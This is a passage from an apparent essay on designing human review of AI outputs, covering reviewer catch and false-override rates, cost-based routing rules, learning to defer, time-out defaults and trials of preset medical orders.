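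PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least a fifth, on average, edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that counted edited drafts as properly reviewed would misclassify these cases. Three quarters of the doctors nevertheless rated the drafts as safe to use.

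Omissions may be especially hard to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. A doctor has to work out what a good answer would contain and see what is missing, which is most of the work of writing the answer.

The experiment was small, with only four planted errors, and it didn't establish how many mistakes the same doctors would make writing from scratch. But four faulty drafts in 18 is a high error rate. If the low-prevalence effect carries over from images to text, doctors may catch an even smaller share of errors when only one draft in a hundred is faulty.

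### Remedies and what they cost

**Deciding before seeing the output.** Giving an answer first doesn't protect reviewers who are willing to change it, although it should help if the problem is seeing the output first. The coin-flip trial showed this, and so does an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment, in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they gave their own reading first, they still abandoned a correct reading for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34%). The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the second leaves out readings that were wrong before the AI's advice appeared.

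Fogliato and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Requiring a first answer could therefore raise the false override rate along with the catch rate. It also makes the reviewer do the whole task, which removes much of the time saving. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends it anyway, together with a one-line note of every disagreement. A year of these notes would show a department where the tool fails on its own patients. That seems a good reason to record first answers even if they do little to prevent errors.

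With no preset option, Omar would still see the model's score, but he would have to choose "pay" or "refuse" himself. He could no longer approve by doing nothing, and deciding would take a click and some thought. The advice could still mislead him, though, since the radiologists in the mammogram experiments went wrong while giving their own ratings. To remove the advice as well, an office would have to hide the recommendation and give reviewers other ways to examine the case, which took people longer in Benk and Miller's word puzzles.

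**Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting.** If only rejections need a reason, accepting is easier and safer for the reviewer. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000, *Accountability and automation bias*) told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. Those participants made fewer automation-related errors. This supports holding people accountable for results in general. The study didn't compare requiring reasons for both decisions with requiring them only for rejections, and direct evidence on that comparison is hard to find. Reviewers can also write a reason without having checked anything. Most of the analysts in the coin-flip trial justified their choices by repeating the agent's arguments. Asking for a fact from the file that the model's summary doesn't mention would be a partial fix.

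**Forced pauses.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several ways of making people think before they accept advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to wait for its suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to decide before seeing it and could then revise. Together, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The added time depends on volume. A 30-second pause would add about eight hours a year to Omar's 1,000 files, but 100 minutes every working day for someone who approves 200 requests a day.

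In Pesapane's experiment, the radiologists also read the scans with heatmaps that highlighted the areas behind the AI's recommendation. When the recommendation came first, they followed wrong advice in 18% of cases, half the earlier rate. The rate for revised readings also fell by half. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the heatmap round always came last and used the same 200 examinations. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows which areas the model relied on but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

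Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation is probably most useful when the reviewer can quickly check it against something else. For example, "Income €2,600, from the March payslip" would send Omar to the right page of Dana's file, while "High income relative to the limit" would only repeat the conclusion.

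Organizations can plant test errors among a system's outputs so that reviewers see errors more often. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a system produces 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, adding 40 planted errors raises the share of faulty outputs from 1% to almost 5%. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again.

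Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure that missed ones never reach a patient or claimant. They may also produce more false overrides, because people who expect errors are more inclined to see them. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes if they don't resemble the system's real errors.

A second reader can catch errors that the first misses. If two doctors each independently catch a third of the faulty drafts, together they catch 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. But two people who read the same persuasive draft will often miss the same error, and if their misses overlap completely, the second reader adds nothing. A second reader can also add false overrides. If either reader can change an output alone and each wrongly changes 5% of the correct ones, together they wrongly change nearly 10%. Breast screening programmes deal with this by having readers discuss the cases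 on which they differ.

AI can serve as the second reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial of nearly 55,000 women in Sweden, one radiologist plus AI had a 4% higher cancer detection rate than two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. The AI read each mammogram separately, so its mistakes could not influence the radiologist's first reading.

When deciding which women to recall, clinicians discounted the AI's flags even though it was identifying cancer at a higher rate. DOTmed, a medical equipment news site, reports that they recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, and 57.2% of those flagged by both radiologists.

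### Two ways to design the whole workflow

Two studies from 2026 changed the structure of the work rather than a single screen. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two versions of AI agents that carry out social science research, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. One version used fixed code to prepare the data and run the statistics, and had three review gates where a person approved the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. The first two gates came before the final estimates were visible, so the person could not approve a method because they liked its result. The other version had no gates, and the model wrote the code itself.

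Experts who didn't know which version they were judging found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs without these constraints and in 16 of 100 with them. It would be a mistake to credit all of this to human review, since the fixed code changed too. A smaller experiment separated the two, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Failure rate | With review gates | Without review gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
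| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs with gates failed, compared with 21 of 40 without gates. This suggests that gates help, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The method of counting failures also favours the gates, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person at the publication gate refused to approve a flawed paper. That is reasonable for a system meant to keep bad papers from being published, but a gatekeeper who rejected everything would have had a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 constrained runs lacked a credible method, yet only 16 counted as failures, presumably because a person withheld many of the others. The constraints did more than block papers, though, since 65 of the constrained runs had a credible method, compared with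 31 of the unconstrained ones.

The study didn't record how long the gatekeepers spent, what they looked at, or how often they rejected sound work, so it gives no catch rate or false override rate. It also can't show whether the gates' placement mattered, because it had no version with the same gates placed after the results. In one case, a study of rural health insurance and inflammation passed the question gate, but a standard statistical check then showed that the comparison was invalid. Early drafts played this down, and the gatekeeper stopped the paper at the publication gate, after the results were in. The gatekeeper seems to have caught the problem because they had a test result that the model hadn't written.

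In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) built AI workflows around a framework humanitarian negotiators use to prepare for talks. It covers each side's positions and interests, their common ground, and the terms neither can give up. The 800 participants, recruited online, had 15 minutes to read 15 documents and prepare to negotiate food deliveries to a fictional refugee camp. One group had only the documents, one also had a chatbot, and one got the framework already filled in by AI. The fourth group got an empty framework, which AI filled in as they asked questions.

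The outcome was coverage, the share of relevant points that people included in their written answers. AI support raised coverage by 3.7 points over the documents alone, and the framework raised it by another 2.4 points over the chatbot. People who started with the empty framework scored 3.2 points higher than those who got it prefilled, although the interval just included zero (−0.1 to 6.5). The empty-framework group also reported less effort and asked for a wider range of analysis. This is some evidence for leaving out a preset answer and suggests that reading a finished analysis can take more effort than building one.

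Ma and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's analysis, so their coverage results can't show whether any of the designs would help people notice one. Other results suggest that people weren't looking very hard for errors. Only 72 of 2,992 messages to the AI asked it to check, correct or support a claim, and participants didn't get better at identifying the risks in their own proposals. Only about half of the people assigned to each version finished the study, and the share differed between versions, which makes the small differences in coverage less certain.

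### When a reviewer adds accuracy and when they reduce it

Whether review helps depends on three rates. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate, and f the false override rate. For a yes-or-no decision, the share of wrong results after review is:

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The first term is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy if it fixes more than it spoils:

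e × c > (1 − e) × f

Omar, with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5%, cut the errors in his 1,000 recommendations from 100 to 85. If the city buys a better model that is wrong only 5% of the time and Omar works exactly as before, he fixes 30 of the 50 errors but spoils about 48 of the 950 correct recommendations. The city ends up with about 68 errors, more than the 50 it would have without his review. His review reduces errors only when the model's error rate is above 7.7%, which is f ÷ (c + f), where c is his catch rate and f is his false override rate.

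In practice, his rates would probably change too. The low-prevalence effect suggests he would catch a smaller share of the errors, but he would probably also override less often in general, so the net effect is unclear. The calculation also treats all errors as equal. A city that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful payment might keep a reviewer who slightly increases the total number of errors.

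Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone on one task and worse on another. The same kind of participants used the same interface with an AI that was right 73% of the time on several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. When classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To improve on this AI's accuracy, a reviewer's catch rate must be more than about 2.7 times their false override rate. The results imply that participants met this threshold for birds but not for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

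A meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so this is mostly evidence about reviewers.

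The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments measured the AI on its own. Human checks of the agents' work were also small. But the earlier analysis, which covered different kinds of AI and almost none of the same papers, had the same main result.

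The comparison with the better of the two is slightly unfair to reviewers, because the researchers know afterwards which one scored higher, while an organisation has to choose in advance. Average accuracy also doesn't capture everything a reviewer is for, such as noticing that a whole batch of files has gone wrong. And most of the 2024 experiments gave people decisions with a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.19, although this could be due to chance.

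In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the newer data, people who got them gained more from AI. Dividing the work also looks more promising in the newer data, where people and AI together did relatively better when they handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. These comparisons are exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. Still, the benefit of dividing the work is consistent with the arithmetic, since a reviewer helps most on outputs that the model often gets wrong and the reviewer often gets right.

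## Which outputs should go to a human reviewer?

To decide which outputs to review, an organisation can compare what a review costs with what it is likely to save.

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, c the cost of one review, and d the reviewer's catch rate. (In the earlier formula, c was the catch rate. Here it is a cost.) Without review, the expected cost of an output is p × L. With review, the organisation pays c, and some errors still get through, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when:

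p × d × L > c

Suppose a review costs $5, which is six minutes of someone paid $50 an hour, and an uncaught error costs $500. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, review saves money on average for any output with more than a 1.25% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer catches only 20%, about the share the inexperienced radiologists caught when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the threshold rises to 5%. Reviewers who catch fewer errors should therefore be sent fewer outputs.

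The rule so far assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. Let f be the false override rate and M the cost of wrongly changing a correct output. Review now pays when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

If f is 5% and a spoiled output costs as much as a missed error, the thresholds are much higher:

| Catch rate | Review pays above (no false overrides) | Review pays above (5% false overrides) | Review does net harm below |
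| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.25% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 5% | 24% | 20% |

In the last column, review would increase expected loss even if it were free. For example, when an output has a 3% chance of being wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, review prevents $12 of expected loss but causes about $24.

### What the rule needs

In practice, p often comes from the model's stated confidence. This is safe only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the outputs with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong.

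In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%).

The model's stated chances of success were better at ranking problems than at predicting how often it would solve them. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The 71% figure is rough because it is based on only nine solved problems.

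A team with time for exactly 600 reviews a day can use a ranking like this to pick the 600 most doubtful outputs. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that an accurate ranking is often enough. But applying a cost threshold requires the actual probabilities, and a manager also needs them to decide whether to hire another reviewer.

One remedy is to set the threshold using outputs that someone has already checked. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) simulated this for an AI judge, a model that grades other models' answers. The system accepted the judge's confident verdicts and escalated the rest. With 96 checked cases, it escalated 32% of verdicts at the median and had an error risk of 5.2%. With 384 cases, these figures fell to 13% and 2.9%. The simulation drew all its cases from one pool of benchmark questions, so it doesn't show what happens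 when the incoming cases change.

Buying a better model may not fix calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Newer models weren't always better calibrated either, so an office that upgrades its model should recheck its threshold.

The rule also depends on whose costs go into L. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies when AI content moderation should pass a decision to a person. It estimates the cost of an error from the business a company loses when customers leave. By these figures, a review costs about 64% as much as an error, so even with a perfect reviewer the rule would send only outputs that were more than 64% likely to be wrong. The estimate includes harm to people who see a violent video that should have been removed only if they stop being customers. If counting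 that harm in full made an error ten times as costly, the threshold would drop to about 6.4%.

In one of their tests, using no human review cost $127. Routing GPT-4o mini's decisions by raw confidence sent 38% of them to people and cost $138, while a trained router that combined several signals sent 16% and cost $38. The $38 figure is too low because the cost formula leaves out the losses from caught errors and then also subtracts them, which counts the benefit of each catch twice. At the stated cost ratio, the router's 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Adding the errors it missed brings the total to roughly $120, only slightly less than with no review. The same correction raises the cost of routing by raw confidence to more than $200.

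### Confident mistakes

Routing by confidence works only if errors are concentrated among low-confidence outputs. If errors were unrelated to confidence, a reviewer who checked the least confident 20% of outputs would see 20% of the errors, the same share as in a random sample of that size. If the reviewer caught 80% of those, only 16% of all errors would be stopped.

If Dana's city reviewed only the uncertain scores, say from 0.3 to 0.7, it would send out her refusal without review, because her score was 0.8.

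*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted how often chatbots reached a wrong legal conclusion while rating their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, did so in 6.7% of all cases, Perplexity AI in 15% and Meta AI in 31.7%. If a law firm reviewed only the answers rated below 9, at ChatGPT's rate 67 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong and go unreviewed.

A second model may not catch the first one's errors, because models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three other models on 12 items that one judge model had graded incorrectly with high confidence. They repeated the wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 18 expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be debatable, since the human raters agreed with each other on only six of the 12 items.

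A check that doesn't use the model's confidence has a better chance of catching such errors. In Dana's case, a line of ordinary code could compare the model's income figure with the one on her form and send any large mismatch to Omar. An office can also have people review a random sample of the outputs it accepts automatically. This is the only one of these checks that doesn't require guessing in advance what will go wrong.

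### From the reject option to learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied this problem for over 50 years as the "reject option", which lets a model decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that recognises patterns such as printed characters. The system should decline when the probability of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. This is the same as the routing rule with a perfect reviewer (d = 1). With the $5 review and $500 error, the threshold is 1%.

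Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to answer. The case may be ambiguous, meaning the evidence fits more than one answer, or novel, meaning the input is unlike anything in the training data. Many models can signal uncertainty about ambiguous cases but can't detect novel ones. A model trained without any payslips that include back wages may misread one and still give its answer a full confidence score, so novel cases often need a separate check on the input.

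There is a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases a model answers, and its accuracy on those cases. Accuracy usually rises if the model answers only the easy ones. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy on automated decisions is therefore hard to evaluate unless the vendor also reports coverage.

Learning to defer accounts for the person's accuracy as well as the model's. The router is trained on past cases for which the correct answer, the model's output and the person's judgment are all known. It then aims to send a case to the person only if the person is more likely than the model to be right. If a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, the model may be very unsure, but sending the scan to a radiologist gains nothing.

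Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that earlier methods for dividing cases between an AI and a person treat the person as equally accurate all day. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire, in one example from 100% towards 70%. Their router, which decides who handles each case, considers how much work the reviewer has already done, so late in a session it may leave a hard case to the AI. It outperformed routers that ignored fatigue, but it wasn't tested with real reviewers, and the simulated ones tired in the way the method assumes.

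*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes in the cost of sending a case to a reviewer the delay it causes for the cases queued behind it. Suppose a perfect reviewer charges $5 per case and an error costs $500. With no queue, the system should defer any answer with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the queue is long and one more case causes $20 of delay, deferring costs $25 and the threshold rises to 5%. In the paper's tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account helped only when the experts couldn't keep up.

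They also address a problem for any office that learns from its own reviews. When the system accepts an answer without review, nobody finds out whether it was wrong. If the system starts accepting a type of answer too early, it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, sends more cases for review at first, and cuts back as results come in. However, it assumes that experts are always right, and the evidence on catch rates suggests they aren't. If Omar wrongly approves an answer, the system records it as correct.

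Much of this research is not yet ready for use in an ordinary office. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most work on learning to defer involves one model and one human and learns the deferral rule from existing data. It adds that few methods handle long-run limits such as staffing. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) warns that error rates can differ between groups of people, and that accountability can become unclear when a model and a human share a decision.

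### How much can reviewers read?

Suppose a company produces 10,000 outputs a day and routes 20% of them to ten reviewers, who each spend six hours a day on reviews. Together the reviewers have 3,600 minutes for 2,000 outputs, or 1.8 minutes per output.

If a proper review takes six minutes, the team can do 600 a day, or 6% of all outputs. The manager can either let reviewers rush through all 2,000 outputs sent to them or send them fewer. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 are wrong, and reviewers catch 20% of errors when they rush and 80% when they have six minutes. Rushing through all 2,000 catches 40 errors. Properly reviewing 600 chosen at random catches about 48, and more if the model ranks likely errors better than chance. The catch rates are invented, but the comparison shows why the threshold for sending outputs to review should depend on how many the staff can review properly.

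Companies that use many agents are already well past this limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimated in October that the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly reading time by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications; 26 in legal, policy and trust; 43 in finance and accounting; and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

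These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Checking a contract or a piece of code takes longer than reading it, so the figures are too low in that respect. But reviewers don't need to read everything an agent writes on the way to a result.

Reading less slows the work if the agents can't proceed without an answer. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The agents were also poor at showing which requests mattered. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. A review queue needs an order of priority, which the agents' requests didn't provide.

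### Confidence, reversibility, stakes or direction

Confidence is only one basis for routing. An organisation can also review actions that are hard to undo, decisions with high stakes, or decisions that go against the person concerned. Here is how each rule would treat three outputs from a benefits office, if "high stakes" means more than €5,000:

| Output | Confidence | Reversibility | Stakes | Direction |
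| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident but wrong refusal of a €300 allowance | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Review |
| Uncertain approval of a €60 travel claim | Review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Confident payment of €20,000 to the wrong bank account | Automatic | Review | Review | Automatic |

Using confidence to choose outputs for review takes little extra work because the score already exists, and it can direct reviewers to cases where the model performs poorly. The main objection is that it misses mistakes with high confidence scores, including two of the three outputs in the table.

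Routing by reversibility saves reviewers' time for mistakes that nobody can fix later. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, combines reversibility with stakes. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, take medium-risk actions but notify an operator, and need explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. However, being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Dana's refusal is easy to reverse, but the software won't reverse it unless she or someone else complains.

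Stakes belong in the routing rule because they determine L. But a threshold applied to each decision separately misses small errors that add up. If a model misreads one type of payslip and wrongly cuts 8,000 payments by €50 each, people lose €400,000 in total, though no case reaches the €5,000 limit. Reviewing a high-stakes case may also be a poor use of time if the reviewer can't tell whether the output is right.

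Routing by direction means automating approvals and reviewing refusals. The routing rule supports this when the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $500 and a wrongful payment costs $100, and a reviewer costs $5 per case, catches 80% of mistakes, and wrongly overrides 5% of correct decisions. Review is then worth its cost for refusals with more than about a 2.5% chance of being wrong, but for approvals only above about 29%. Most approvals could go out automatically, while a refusal could skip review only if it were very unlikely to be wrong.

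The strongest objection is that a wrong approval can also hurt people. A claimant may have to repay the money after spending it, and a borrower may get a loan they can't afford. In mammography triage, where the favourable output is "all clear", a wrong one delays cancer treatment. When places are limited, as in hiring, automatically approving some applicants means rejecting others. Automatic approvals also attract fraud once people learn what gets through. Using direction to decide what gets reviewed seems best suited to benefits and similar claims, where a wrong approval costs the organisation a modest amount and does the claimant little harm.

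Selecting outputs by direction may still send reviewers too many cases. If 30% of the company's 10,000 daily outputs are refusals, the team would have 3,000 to review each day but could review only 600. The company would have to rank the refusals, hire more reviewers, or send some out unreviewed.

An organisation can also change the rule as evidence comes in. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, documentation for software that companies use to respond to security alerts, suggests asking for approval on each action in a new workflow's first few runs and switching to full automation once the workflow is trusted. Staged prescription renewal follows a similar pattern. A few runs may reveal a broken workflow, but they provide little evidence about rare errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, there is about an 82% chance that the first 20 contain no errors.

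### When nobody answers

A workflow that sends cases to a reviewer also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't respond. It can approve the case, refuse it, escalate it to someone else, or wait. If it approves the case, the reviewer has only a veto, even if the organisation calls the step an approval, because the case goes ahead unless the reviewer objects in time.

In one of Elastic's examples, an alert suggests that an attacker has broken into a computer. An AI classifies the evidence, and the workflow prompts an analyst to decide whether to disconnect the computer from the network, then waits up to 72 hours for an answer. If nobody answers, the step fails, and the computer stays connected unless someone has added a fallback. This default avoids disconnecting a healthy computer by mistake, but it also gives a real attacker at least three days of access.

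Default time limits differ between versions of Elastic's software, so changing versions can change what happens when nobody answers a request, even if nobody edits the workflow. In one version, a simple approval request fails after 24 hours and a request for more detailed input fails after 72. In another, the request for input has no default limit and waits until someone responds. An administrator can also set a limit for the whole workflow, and the software cancels the run when that time is up.

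Sending a request to several people makes an answer more likely, but Elastic's software accepts only the first response, so a reviewer who spends ten minutes finding a problem may be too late. Elastic also recommends designing requests for speed, with the decision in the first line and often just a yes-or-no field. That makes sense during an attack, but in a benefits office it could encourage the quick confirmations that let errors through.

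AWS advises organisations to set time-outs that pass the case to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, because otherwise agents can stall indefinitely. Escalation works if the first reviewer is ill and the second has time, but it doesn't add review capacity. If the company above routes 2,000 outputs a day and reviews 600 properly, its backlog grows by 1,400 a day regardless of who is assigned the cases.

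A "safe default" can also be hard to identify. For Dana's claim, the city could compare the expected harm of paying with that of refusing. If it considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment, it should pay on time-out unless the probability that she is ineligible is above about 83%. Her score was 0.8, so even with the model's mistake, the office should have paid her. This calculation needs a calibrated score too, and it would be a poor guide if people could deliberately cause a time-out, for example by flooding the queue with claims.

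When a time-out decides a case, the record should show that no person made the decision, whatever the outcome. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, reasons and time for every oversight decision. The city could log only the time of Dana's refusal, because no reviewer made that decision.

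## What have defaults done in medicine and health insurance?

When a doctor orders a drug in an electronic health record, the form usually has some fields filled in already, such as the number of tablets. These presets involve no AI, so they show what a default can do without a prediction.

### Preset orders

Montoy and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns of Opioid Prescribing in Emergency Departments*, changed the preset number of opioid tablets several times, in random order, at two California emergency departments and compared what clinicians prescribed under each setting. The 104 clinicians wrote 4,320 opioid prescriptions. For each extra tablet in the preset, they prescribed an average of 0.19 more tablets per prescription (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22). At that rate, lowering the preset from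 15 tablets to 5 would cut the average prescription by about two tablets.

The 0.19 figure is like a flip rate for a numerical choice, and it is much lower than the 0.72 in the coin-flip trial. These clinicians may have had a usual number in mind, and a preset comes with no argument against changing it. Because the preset changed at random, it contained no information about the patient, although some clinicians may have read it as the hospital's advice.

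Making the first prescription smaller may not reduce the total amount of opioids a patient gets. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* describes a randomized trial of a 10-tablet default at 36 clinical sites, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. The default led clinicians to prescribe less at first, and patients did not use significantly more health services afterwards, which they might have done if many had been left in pain. But the total dose prescribed over 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference, or some patients may have come back for more.

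The main reason to prescribe fewer tablets is to reduce the risk of addiction. Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, cite earlier work showing that emergency prescriptions can lead to opioid use disorder, and that the risk rises with the dose. Smaller prescriptions should therefore reduce that risk, but this is an inference from prescription size, because Montoy and colleagues did not measure addiction.

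### Predictions that trigger a default

A hospital can also use software to decide which patients a default applies to. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tried this with cancer clinicians in Pennsylvania. They wanted more serious-illness conversations, in which a clinician asks what a patient understands about the illness and what matters to them. A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. Every week, clinicians got an email that compared their record of such conversations with their colleagues' and listed high-risk patients due for a visit. On the day of the visit, clinicians also got a text message about each of these patients unless they had opted out. The text reminder was the default, but the clinician still had to start the conversation.

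Two other trials preset an order for a palliative care consultation, which focuses on a patient's symptoms and quality of life. *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (Courtright and colleagues, 2024) covered 24,065 patients in 11 American hospitals. Without using machine learning, the record system placed the order for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, and the doctor could cancel it. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm picked out 562 patients with advanced cancer from their health records, and clinicians who declined the order had to justify it.

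| Trial | What triggered the default | Change in what clinicians did | Change in later care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manz and colleagues | Machine-learning estimate of the risk of death | Conversations at 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients, up from 3.6% | Less cancer drug treatment near the end of life (7.5% of patients, down from 10.4%, in the longer follow-up) |
| Courtright and colleagues | Age and diagnosis | Consultations for 43.9% of patients, up from 16.6% | No change in length of hospital stay; more discharges to hospice |
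| Parikh and colleagues | Automated algorithm applied to health records | Consultations for 44% of patients, compared with 8% under usual care | Less cancer drug treatment near the end of life (6%, compared with 16%) |

All three defaults clearly changed what clinicians did, but it is less clear that they made patients better off. Stopping chemotherapy in the last weeks of life often spares people side effects for little loss, but it is a treatment decision and doesn't measure how they felt. In Courtright's trial, deaths in hospital were about as common with the default order as without it.

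Clinicians also kept a lot of discretion under the prompts. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* followed Manz's trial through 41,021 encounters with 20,506 patients. Conversations with high-risk patients rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of encounters, so even with the prompts, clinicians recorded no conversation in about six out of seven encounters with these patients.

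None of these trials shows that a hospital needs machine learning to get such an effect. Manz and colleagues compared the whole package with usual care, so their results can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the emails, the comparison with colleagues or the text messages. Courtright and colleagues used a default based on a rule that a clerk could apply, and the share of patients getting a consultation rose by 27 percentage points, to 2.6 times the previous level. A prediction may still be worthwhile if it finds patients whom a simple rule would miss, or if there are too few specialists to see everyone the rule selects. The hospitals in Courtright's trial had to find staff for the extra consultations.

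### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI score helped determine how many radiologists read the scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans that scored 10 went to two. At least one radiologist therefore read every scan, and the threshold only determined whether a second one did. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

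| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

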